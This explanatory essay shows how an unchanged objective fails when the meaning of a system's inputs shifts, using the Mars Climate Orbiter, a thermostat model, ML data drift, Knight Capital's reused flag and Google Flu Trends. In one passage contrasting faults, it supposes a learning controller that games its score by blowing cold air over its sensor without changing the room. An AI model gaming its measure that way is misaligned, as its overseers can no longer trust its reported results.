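# When the meaning of an AI system's inputs changes and its objective does not

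## How an input can change its meaning without an error

Automated systems act on signals, which are numbers, codes, labels and field names that stand for things in the world. A convention links each signal to what it stands for and fixes its unit, definition and scope. For example, a field called "distance" that holds the value 8 can mean eight miles or eight kilometres, and you can't tell which from the number alone. If someone upstream changes the convention without telling anyone, the system keeps applying its old formula to values that now stand for something else. No error message appears, because the new values arrive in the same format as the old ones. This is a silent meaning change, and the unchanged formula is a fixed objective.

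### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known case is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA launched in December 1998 and lost on 23 September 1999 as it fired its engine to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them. Each firing also pushed it slightly off its path. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES, wrote the impulse of each firing to a file for the navigation software. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each push by that factor.

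For four months, format errors kept navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from using the files. Engineers fixed the errors, and the navigators began using the files in April 1999. Within a week, the data seemed to understate the thrusters' effect. The navigators could not easily tell by how much, because they tracked the craft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust pointed across that line. They also pursued the problem by e-mail and never used the project's formal anomaly procedure. In a second report, NASA (2000) found that part of the team had never embraced the procedure, and that project leaders had not made staff feel responsible for escalating a problem until someone resolved it.

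The planned altitude for the first closest approach was 226 km. About an hour before the engine burn, new tracking data put the figure as low as 110 km. The lowest approach the craft could survive was 80 km. NASA later calculated that it had come in at about 57 km. Engineers found the unit error on 29 September, six days after the loss.

The format errors had kept the files out of use until somebody fixed them, but the unit error remained in the repaired files and did not prevent their use. Nobody changed a unit in flight. "It was launched that way," Noel Hinners of Lockheed Martin, the company that built the spacecraft, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* (October 1999). Hinners added that data exchanges for the previous orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, had been entirely metric. The file's units differed from both the specification and the earlier mission's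 practice, but the people reading the file had no reason to suspect this. They expected the new spacecraft to resemble the old one in many other ways too.

### A model with three parts

A convention *e* turns the state of the world *s*, or the part of it that matters to the task, into a signal *x* = *e*(*s*). The system that reads *x* has its own rule *d* for turning the signal back into a description of the world, and an objective *u* that scores the description. It chooses actions to maximise *u*(*d*(*x*)). As long as *d* reverses *e*, *d*(*e*(*s*)) = *s*, and the system in effect maximises *u*(*s*), as its designers intended.

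Now someone replaces *e* with *e′* and leaves *d* alone. The system still maximises *u*(*d*(*x*)), but *x* has become *e′*(*s*), so what it maximises is

*u*(*d*(*e′*(*s*))).

The formula for *u* is the same as before, but as a function of the world it is a different objective, and the state that scores best on it may be one that nobody wanted. With the orbiter, *s* was an impulse in newton-seconds, *e′* divided it by 4.45, and *d* treated the result as newton-seconds. Each error changed the trajectory very little. But the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because the craft's solar array was lopsided and sunlight pushed on one side, and over nine months the errors put the craft some 170 km too low.

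A thermostat shows the mechanism with easier numbers. Suppose it controls a powerful unit that can both heat and cool, and its owner has set it to 20. The sensor reports the room's temperature *T* in Celsius, so *e*(*T*) = *T*, and the thermostat uses the reading *x* unchanged, so *d*(*x*) = *x*. Its objective is to keep the gap between the reading and the setting small: *u* = −|*d*(*x*) − 20|. This objective is highest when the room is at 20 °C.

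A technician then fits a sensor that reports Fahrenheit, so that *e′*(*T*) = 1.8*T* + 32. The thermostat now maximises −|1.8*T* + 32 − 20|, or −|1.8*T* + 12|. The maximum is at *T* = −12/1.8, or about −6.7 °C.

| Actual room temperature | Reading, old sensor | Reading, new sensor | Gap from the setting of 20, new sensor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 20 | 68 | 48 too high | cool |
| 10 °C | 10 | 50 | 30 too high | cool |
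| 0 °C | 0 | 32 | 12 too high | cool |
| −6.7 °C | −6.7 | 20 | none | hold |
| −20 °C | −20 | −4 | 24 too low | heat |

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 for Celsius, and its new sensor reports Fahrenheit. A comfortable room now reads 68, so the cooling starts. It is still running when the water in the pipes freezes, because the sensor then reads 32. In the reverse case, with the thermostat set to 68 for Fahrenheit and a new sensor reporting Celsius, a room at 20 °C would read 20 and the unit would heat it towards 68 °C.

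The two scales agree only at −40, so a technician who tested the new sensor in a freezer at that temperature would find nothing wrong with it. More generally, a test value reveals a change of convention only if *e* and *e′* treat that value differently.

Some objectives also survive a change of unit. A controller that heats the coldest of three rooms only compares readings with one another. Converting to Fahrenheit preserves their order, so if all three sensors switch together, the controller still chooses the right room. If only the sensor in the coldest room switches, the controller fails. That room, at 18 °C, now reads 64.4 while its neighbours read 19 and 20, so the controller heats the neighbours instead. An objective survives the change if the state that scores best under *u*(*d*(*e′*(*s*))) is still the one that scored best before. Objectives with a fixed number in them, such as a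 set point, a threshold or a price limit, are the most exposed to a change of unit.

### Whether the score shows the fault

How long the thermostat's fault lasts depends a good deal on where its score comes from. Suppose the building's owner judges it by the average gap between reading and setting in its own log. Just after the swap, the log shows a gap of 48. The gap shrinks as the room cools, reaching zero at −6.7 °C. The score relies on the same changed convention as the thermostat's decisions, so it improves as the room moves further from the intended temperature.

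A weak unit would reveal the problem, because only a unit strong enough to freeze the room can bring its score back to normal. A unit that could heat but not cool would switch off, and the room would settle at whatever temperature the weather allowed. If that were 10 °C, the log would keep showing a gap of 30 until somebody investigated.

If the owner also has a second thermometer that still reports Celsius, the thermostat behaves just as badly, but the second thermometer shows that the room is 26.7 degrees colder than it should be. The owner can detect the fault because the change affected the inputs to the decision but not the measure of the outcome.

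*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes a hypothetical case of this second sort, in which a model predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. An engineer switches the model's geographical features to a better maps service, which returns distances in kilometres instead of miles. A five-mile trip now enters the model as 8. The riders' actual tips do not depend on the maps service, so anyone who compares the predictions with the tips can see that the predictions have got worse. But Shankar and Parameswaran point out that in deployed systems the true outcomes often arrive late or for only some of the predictions, and sometimes never arrive.

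The orbiter is another example, because its real altitude at Mars did not depend on the units in a file. In the week before arrival, the navigators' estimate of the closest approach had already fallen from 226 km to between 150 and 170 km. Over the last day, the pull of Mars made the tracking data far more informative, and this gave the figure of 110 km with an hour left. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but had never finished analysing or testing it, and the onboard schedule left no time to send one.

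Figures in the correct unit had been available for months, because the spacecraft's own software made the same calculation as SM_FORCES and transmitted the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn about these figures until long after launch. NASA concluded that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the units problem.

A silent meaning change can do the same damage as a badly chosen objective or a gamed score, which are more familiar faults, but it differs from both. A badly chosen objective is wrong from the start. A thermostat set to 20 in a greenhouse of orchids that need 25 does the wrong thing even with a perfect sensor, and the remedy is to change *u*. Gaming manipulates the score, as when a tenant who wants more heating holds an ice pack against the sensor, or a controller that learns by trial and error learns to blow cold air over the sensor without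 changing the room. In a silent meaning change, the objective was right when it was installed and nobody is trying to manipulate the score; the technician who fitted the Fahrenheit sensor may well have thought it was the better part.

### Data drift and concept drift

People who run machine-learning models already watch for changes in their data. Data drift is a change in P(X), which is how often different values of the model's inputs X occur. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which is how the outcome Y that the model predicts relates to those inputs. Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate both with taxi rides. On New Year's Eve, more rides take place near Times Square, so P(X) changes, but similar rides still earn similar tips. In a recession, people take the same rides but tip less, so P(Y|X) changes.

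The vocabulary is not settled, and many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) does so, and calls a change in P(X) "virtual" drift and a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can detect a change in P(X) from the inputs alone, but usually needs to know the outcomes to detect a change in P(Y|X). Cerqueira and colleagues note that the two categories can overlap.

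A change of convention can look like either kind, because both definitions concern the signal, and the convention determines which signal represents each state of the world. Suppose the world has not changed, so the same states *s* occur as often as before and lead to the same outcomes. If each signal value stands for a single state, then before the change P(Y | X = *x*) was the chance of the outcome in the state that *e* maps to *x*. Afterwards it is the chance of the outcome in the state that *e′* maps to *x*, which may be a different state.

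Switching the taxi distances from miles to kilometres looks like data drift and concept drift at once. Every recorded distance goes up by 61%, as if New Yorkers had started taking longer rides, which looks like data drift. The rides recorded as 8 are now five-mile rides, with the tips of five-mile rides, which looks like concept drift.

Other changes show up only as concept drift or only as data drift. For example, a payment field might hold 1 for card and 2 for cash. Half of the riders use each, and 60% of card riders but only 10% of cash riders tip above the threshold. If an update swaps the two codes, the field still contains equal numbers of 1s and 2s, so a check on how often each value occurs will pass. But the share of large tips among riders coded 1 drops from 60% to 10%. The model's owners would see concept drift and could plausibly conclude that card riders have become less generous.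 If the update instead replaces code 1 with an unused code, 7, and leaves code 2 unchanged, the change looks like data drift: a new payment method seems to have appeared, card payments seem to have stopped, and riders coded 2 tip as before.

Cerqueira and colleagues built a benchmark that includes a change close to the first of these. They ran 14 drift-detection methods on seven real datasets into which they had injected four kinds of drift, including a swap of class labels. Their swap affects the outcome and the one in the payment example affects an input, but in both cases two labels trade meanings while the things they describe stay the same.

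A controller can also hide the change by bringing its readings back to their old range. The thermostat's readings clustered around 20 before the swap, and they cluster around 20 again once the room has cooled to −6.7 °C. Anyone who compared this month's readings with last year's, but missed the hours when the room was cooling, would see no drift.

Changes with different origins can look alike in the joint distribution of the data and still call for different responses. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) explains this in general terms by treating data as the product of a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise: X*ᵢ* := *fᵢ*(pa*ᵢ*, U*ᵢ*), where pa*ᵢ* stands for the causes and U*ᵢ* for the noise. Drift is a change in some part of this system, which may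 be the noise that feeds the first variables in the chain, one of the functions, a common cause of two variables, or a variable's list of direct causes.

In one of their examples, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes over time, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment is as effective as before. A hospital that looked only at the records might conclude that the treatment had stopped working.

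A convention is one of the functions in this scheme. When the maps service changes, the function that turns a trip into a recorded distance changes, but the function that turns a trip into a tip does not. Barboza and colleagues prove that when a change of this type occurs upstream of an outcome whose own function stays the same, the relation between the outcome and its direct causes also stays the same. The model can no longer track that relation, because its input is the recorded distance and the rider responds to the actual trip.

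The right repair depends on what changed. If riders' habits have changed, the model has to learn the new habits from new data. If the unit has changed, multiplying each distance by 0.62 restores the old inputs without retraining. Retraining anyway can make matters worse, because a history that mixes miles with kilometres will fit the model to a relation that held in neither period. Shankar and Parameswaran similarly argue that retraining can fix a slow shift in the data, whereas a silent error in the pipeline needs an engineer immediately. In the kilometres case, the clue they point to is a shift in the whole column. A few odd trip distances are normal, but it is unusual for all of them to rise on the same day. A test that reliably separates the two is harder to build than it sounds.

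### An early description in machine learning

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) lists "unstable data dependencies" among the long-term maintenance problems of machine-learning systems. If a team building a model uses, for convenience, an input that another team's system already produces, the other team can change that input at any time. The input can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as when it comes from a second model that updates itself over time.

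Their most telling example is a correction. An input has been miscalibrated for a long time, the model has fitted itself to the error, and then the input's owners quietly fix it. In the notation used above, *d* has absorbed the fault in *e*. Suppose a thermometer has always read 2 degrees high and a controller has learned to subtract 2. After someone repairs the thermometer, the controller still subtracts 2, so it treats a room at 20 °C as if it were at 18 °C and heats it to 22 °C. The system does worse with the new signal even though the signal is more accurate, and an audit of the thermometer would find no fault. The people who make this kind of change have no particular reason to warn anyone, because from their point of view they have fixed a bug.

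Sculley and colleagues also explained why such changes are hard to trace. Compilers and linkers can identify when one piece of code depends on another. Comparable tools for data were far less common, so a team could build long chains of borrowed inputs that nobody had mapped. Inputs also tend to be passed as plain integers and decimals. They list this as a warning sign, the "plain-old-data type smell", and argue that in a robust system a parameter should be marked as a decision threshold or a log-odds multiplier (a weight on a logarithmic scale of probability). The same applies to units. A schema, the formal description of a data format, usually gives field names, types and allowed values. A schema that required only a number would have accepted both pound-force seconds and newton-seconds.

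They suggested freezing a copy of the borrowed signal and using it until someone had vetted the new version. This keeps *e* fixed until the team is ready to change *d*. They acknowledged, however, that the frozen copy goes stale and that somebody has to maintain several versions of the same signal.

Eleven years later, practitioners still report the problem. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), an interview study of people who turn machine-learning prototypes into working products, describes silent data errors that crept in when development and operations teams cut back on coordination to save time. The errors did not break the pipeline, but they gradually made the models less correct and carried through into business decisions. One interviewee had automated alerts that called in an engineer whenever a production feed contained "missing data". Such an alert would catch an empty distance field,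 but not one filled with distances in kilometres.

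## Knight Capital, 2012: a reused flag in an automated trading system

Knight Capital was an American broker that carried out share orders for other brokers and accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had given a new meaning to an old flag in its order system, and one server still acted on the old meaning. Most of the public detail comes from the stock market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), particularly its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

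### Parent and child orders

A customer who wants 10,000 shares may not find 10,000 for sale in one place at a good price. Knight's trading platform therefore passed such a "parent" order to a router named SMARS, which sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on what each had available. The router needs a running count of the shares bought so that it can stop when the total reaches the size of the parent order.

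SMARS contained an old routine, Power Peg, which started when a flag was set to "yes". A function added up the shares as the routine's child orders went through, and the routine stopped sending orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an undated account whose writer heard the story second- or third-hand from Knight insiders, adds that Power Peg served traders who wanted to keep an offer open at a fixed price, and that it renewed the offer each time somebody took it. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where setting the flag to "yes" could still start it.

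### Two changes, seven years apart

In 2005 Knight's programmers wanted the counting function for another application, so they moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. Power Peg could still start, but without the count it could no longer detect that an order was complete. The SEC found that nobody had retested Power Peg after the move. In the insiders' version, its tests did begin to fail, and the engineers deleted them because nobody used the feature any more. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody set the flag.

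The second change came with the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme to give small investors better prices, which was due to open on 1 August 2012. Brokers had little time to prepare. Fortune (2012) reported that the scheme had won approval only a month earlier, and that the exchange had changed its trading rules 35 times that year. Knight wrote new code for SMARS and reused the Power Peg flag to switch it on. The programmers intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would start only the new code. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they reused the flag because each order message had a fixed set of bits for such options, and none was free.

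Knight kept the same flag but changed its meaning, so every server that read it needed the new code. Starting on 27 July, Knight copied that code to its eight servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one server, which still read "yes" as an instruction to run Power Peg. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

This went unnoticed before 1 August because retail orders did not start until then. According to the insiders' account, an earlier trial of such orders on one live server succeeded, but that server already had the new code.

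### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. On any of the seven updated servers, the flag starts the new code, which buys 500 shares and stops. On the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg, which sends a child order for 100 shares and, once that order is filled, sends another. In 2003 Power Peg would have counted the shares bought and stopped after the fifth purchase. In 2012 it has no count, so it keeps sending orders as fast as the machine allows. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

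An order to sell 500 shares goes wrong in the same way, except that Knight ends up selling shares it does not have.

Power Peg processed 212 small orders from retail customers. In response, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. On average, each customer order led to about 19,000 trades totaling nearly 1.9 million shares.

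No customer had asked for the surplus. It went into an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automated control enforced it. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it would have to buy back.

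Trading on this scale also moved prices against Knight. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the volume. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 (Wagner, Associated Press, 2012). Knight then had to sell the shares it had bought, and Goldman Sachs agreed to take them at a discount (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, 2012). Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million, and it took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position.

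### Why removing the new code made things worse

The New York Stock Exchange noticed the trouble and contacted Knight within minutes of the 9:30 opening, as Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported, and by 9:58 trading volume on the exchange was six times its recent average. Senior staff at Knight could see large positions building up on their main risk-monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that held the surplus mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system had produced it. They looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two people briefed on the matter, cited in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*.

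During the search, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still had the flag set to "yes" because nobody had changed the systems that produced them. All eight servers now had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg on every one of them.

Returning to the old code was a reasonable thing to try. John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, defended it in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), asking whether anyone should be surprised that a team with a problem in new code goes back to the last version that worked. The old version had run for years without this fault, but Knight had not used the flag in those years, so the code had only been shown to work with the old orders. The engineers restored the code but not the orders. To roll back safely, they would also have had to change the orders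 back or stop them.

### Ninety-seven e-mails

Knight's own software detected a problem an hour and a half before the losses began. Some customers had sent retail orders for pre-market trading. When SMARS processed these, from about 8:01, an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff by 9:30, roughly one a minute.

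Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them after the market opened either, although they named the routine that was causing the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included the e-mails in its system monitoring.

Allspaw was wary of this conclusion, since knowing how the morning ended makes ninety-seven e-mails sound like a lot. He wanted to know whether the system had sent such messages before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether they contained enough information for an engineer to act on. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier, so anyone who opened one of the e-mails could easily have read "Power Peg disabled" as the expected state. They would have had to ask why an order was trying to use Power Peg at all to see the problem.

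### A deployment error or a change of meaning?

Many accounts treat the case as a botched software installation. The day after the incident, Knight Capital Group (2012) blamed its "installation of trading software". The SEC (2013) named two "critical technology missteps" in its press release announcing a $12 million penalty: moving the counting function in 2005 and deploying software incorrectly in 2012. The release did not mention the reuse of the flag. Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a widely shared retelling for software engineers, describes a firm ruined by "a failed deployment" and argues that automated deployment would have avoided the error.

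If the technician had copied the code to all eight servers, a "yes" in the flag would have meant the same thing on each of them, and reusing the flag would have done no harm. The missed copy also explains why the trouble started on one server while the other seven worked properly. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have prevented the failure.

A server that misses an update usually just lacks the new feature, but the eighth server did something much worse because the flag already had a meaning there. One of the first readers to comment on *Knightmare* advised, "Never re-purpose a variable." *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) makes the same point in an imagined classroom discussion. The teacher calls the case an "erroneous deployment", and a pupil replies that Knight could have added a new kind of message instead of reusing a flag. An old server would then have crashed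 on receiving a message it could not handle, a supervising program would have restarted it, and the updated servers would have carried on.

The failed rollback is even better evidence. The missed copy on the eighth server does not explain why the other seven, which the technician had updated correctly, also went wrong as soon as the restored old code received orders that used the flag in its new sense.

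The SEC's order refers to "orders sent with the repurposed flag", which suggests that the flag travelled with each trading order and was therefore a signal from upstream. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes it that way too, as does Martin Barry, another of Doug Seven's readers, who added that turning the flag off would probably have meant changing the system that generated the orders. Petricek's teacher gives a different account, roughly that Knight deployed the new version and then turned the flag on, which would make the flag a setting inside the software and so part of the installation.

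The failure was both a deployment error and a change of meaning, since each server was supposed to get the flag's new meaning when the new code was installed. That installation failed on one server. The change of meaning explains why the failure produced valid-looking trades instead of an error, and why it spread when the engineers tried to undo it.

The size of the loss, which neither description explains, depended on the 2005 change. If its count of filled shares had still worked, Power Peg would have handled the retail orders by the wrong method but stopped once they were filled. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in, 2013), J. R. Varma considered the untested 2005 change the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious.

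Varma was less convinced by the SEC's criticism that SMARS lacked adequate checks, such as comparing the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. Other Knight systems had already checked the orders, and code that only receives calls from other code does not normally repeat such checks. Relying on earlier checks is sensible for errors in the incoming orders, but these 212 orders were fine when they reached SMARS. The fault arose inside SMARS, so no upstream check could have caught it.

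It is also unclear how much an automated deployment would have helped. Allspaw pointed out that the SEC never explained why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. According to the insiders' account, the technician used a script that could not connect to one server, skipped it and reported success. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failure, also mentions a deployment script that failed silently. The SEC's order mentions no script, and the insiders' account differs from it on other points, including the number of servers, which the insiders put at ten. If there was a script, Knight had already automated part of the deployment, and the script's false report of success hid the missed server.

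Knight had made a similar mistake before, without any new code. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. The following Monday, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automated price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that specific problem and for having no way to test whether its other systems were relying on stale data.

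## Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015: when a search stopped meaning an illness

The meaning of a web search can shift over months without anyone planning it, unlike the meaning of Knight's flag, which programmers changed deliberately for a launch on a known date. From November 2008 to August 2015, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate flu levels in the United States, and later in more than two dozen other countries. In January 2013, its US estimate reached more than twice the official figure.

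The official figure comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Each week, nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report how many of their patients had a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC then calculates what percentage of all visits were for such an illness. This percentage took one to two weeks to appear, while Google could estimate it within about a day.

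### From searches to doctor visits

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the original model. They counted the 50 million most common US searches week by week from 2003. If *Q* is the share of a region's searches that concern flu-like illness, and *P* is the share of doctor visits for it, the model is

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*) + ε,

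where logit(*P*) is the natural logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), ε is an error term, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that Google fitted to past CDC figures. For small percentages, this makes *P* roughly proportional to *Q* raised to the power β₁. If β₁ were 1, a 50% rise in flu searches would raise the estimate of visits by about 50%, whatever had caused the rise.

The team used a program to choose which searches counted towards *Q*. It tested each of the 50 million searches separately in each of nine regions and ranked them by how well they reproduced the CDC's figures. The team then added up the top-ranked searches and got the best fit with 45, all connected in some way with flu, such as its symptoms, remedies or complications. Searches about high school basketball, which is played in the flu months, ranked lower. The fit dropped sharply when the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".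 The team fitted the final model to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) and tested it on 42 later weeks, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

In the notation used earlier, the state *s* is the level of illness and *d* is the fitted formula. The convention *e*, which turns illness into searches, consisted of the habits of millions of people and the design of the page they were using. Nobody had written it down, so Google's engineers could only infer it from five years of data. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that it might not hold. In a pandemic, healthy people might search out of panic, and the recall of a popular cold remedy might set off a false alert.

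### Too low in 2009, too high by 2013

When the swine flu pandemic came in the spring of 2009, the model missed it. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced much of the error to searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis. These made up almost half of the original model's search volume, and during the pandemic people made fewer of them than the number of flu visits would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the visits closely. The new virus may have caused different complications, and people may search differently when they fall ill in warm weather.

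Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The new model used about 160 searches instead of about 40, and the share of its search volume that came from searches for flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared both models with the official figures. The last column of the table shows Google's total of excess visits for the outbreak divided by the official total. Excess visits are those above the level expected at that time of year without an epidemic.

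| Outbreak in the US | Model in use | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess ÷ official excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | revised | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | revised | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

The largest gap came in the week starting 13 January 2013, when Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. The overestimates had begun long before that winter. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that Google's figure was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013.

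### Changes to the search page

Lazer and colleagues thought the most likely cause was Google's own search engine, which its engineers adjust constantly. Google's search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Suppose the results page starts suggesting "flu treatment" to people who search for "flu". If 1,000 people search for "flu" and half of them click on the suggestion, Google counts 1,500 flu searches instead of 1,000. With β₁ equal to 1, an estimate of 4% of visits becomes almost 6%, although nobody else has fallen ill. Listing possible illnesses when people search for "fever" could have a similar effect, because some people whose fever has another cause will click on "flu".

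The evidence for this was indirect because Google never published the list of searches Flu Trends used. Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose frequency follows a given curve. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. The new suggestions could plausibly have encouraged those searches.

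Google's announcements only partly fit the argument. Lazer and colleagues dated the suggested searches to June 2011, two months before their run of high estimates began. However, the post they cite, *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011), gives Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and film casts as examples and does not mention health. *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008) also shows that Google was already suggesting related searches before Flu Trends existed.

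Two announcements from February 2012 are more relevant. Zeiger (2012), in *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, wrote that people who searched for symptoms would now often see a list of possible conditions to click on. According to Zeiger, many people already searched for a condition after searching for symptoms, so the list made this easier. Two weeks later, Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) reported that related searches would appear more widely. But neither change can explain errors from before February, and Google's estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of January 2012.

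### Press coverage and overfitting

Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which they said led worried people to search for it (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*, 2013). They had seen this on a small scale in 2008, when the New York Times printed one of the search terms the model used and searches for it rose immediately. The engineers had designed the system's filters for sudden spikes around the usual effect of a news story, which lasts three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season.

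Even if the engineers were right, the meaning of a search had silently changed from a sign of illness to, often, a sign of worry. The dispute is over whether journalists or Google's designers caused the change.

In a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer and colleagues objected that press coverage could not explain the large proportional errors of the winter before. They also pointed out that the model had coped with the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and with swine flu in 2009, when coverage was probably at least as heavy. This second point is weaker because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data that included the bird flu winter and the first months of swine flu. The program had therefore favoured searches that tracked doctor visits despite the coverage. Only the autumn of 2009 tested the model on new data during a scare, and it did fairly well, with a peak slightly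 below the official one.

Overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data, is a different kind of fault because it is present in *d* from the first day and needs no change in *e*. With 50 million candidate searches and 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match the flu figures without having much to do with flu. Lazer and colleagues called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which explains well why it missed an outbreak in spring. Overfitting explains the errors of 2011 to 2013 less well, because an overfitted model should go wrong as soon as it is given new data, and the revised model underestimated flu only modestly in its first autumn.

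Google's engineers ran a test that helps to separate the explanations. They calculated what a model of the same type would have estimated for the worst week if it had been retrained on data from 2003 to 2012. The retrained model's estimate was 8.21%, compared with the live model's 10.56% and the CDC's 4.52%. Retraining removed about two-fifths of the error, so part of the change was probably already present in earlier data. The rest was either new that winter or beyond what the old method could learn. The live model added its searches together, so a surge in a few of them could raise the whole estimate. A method that gave each search its own weight reduced the estimate to 5.82%.

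Press coverage probably explains much of the jump in 2012–13, but it does not explain the previous year's excess well. Changes to the search page are a plausible cause of that excess, but the evidence consists of correlations and announcements that only partly fit. Counting the flu searches that came from clicks on suggestions would test this explanation directly. Recent papers still give different explanations. *Epidemiological methods in transition* (2025) cites spurious correlations, overfitting and media coverage, while *GoogleTrendArchive* (2026), which describes a year-long archive of search trends, cites changes to the platform and in users' behaviour.

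### Why two-week-old figures did better

The level of flu usually changes slowly from one week to the next, so a slightly old count is a good guide to the present. The simplest forecast that Lazer and colleagues tried was

flu*ₜ* = α + β × flu*ₜ₋₂*,

where flu*ₜ* is the CDC's percentage in week *t*, and α and β are fitted constants. It uses no searches, so no change in how people search can mislead it. A fuller version, which also took account of the time of year, was off by 0.311 percentage points on average in their 2014 comparison. Flu Trends was off by 0.486.

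Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232. The combined formula included a term for how far Flu Trends had recently been from the CDC's figures, which helped because the errors persisted from week to week. If Google's estimate was three points too high two weeks ago, it is probably too high today, and the formula can subtract part of the excess even if nobody knows what caused it.

Flu Trends had not been using this information. Stefansen (2014) explained in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google trained the model on the CDC's figures and then left it to run for the season. The engineers had announced that for 2013–14 they would damp surges driven by the news and would weight searches separately. But Stefansen described that season's model as retrained but "still using the original method", so it is unclear how much of the plan was used. The model's estimates were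 lower, but they still exceeded the CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and the peak was about 30% too high.

For the 2014–15 season, Google finally built a US model that used CDC figures as the season went on. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that it was not much better than earlier versions. Google closed the public service in August 2015 and, according to its post *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), passed the search data to research groups and the CDC.

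To test what such a correction could have achieved, Kandula and Shaman trained a standard statistical model on Google's estimates and the CDC figures available at the time, including preliminary ones. The model cut the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62 for 2012–13 and by 44% overall in the other seasons. Adding the corrected estimates to a forecast based on CDC data also made that forecast more accurate, so the searches still carried useful information about flu.

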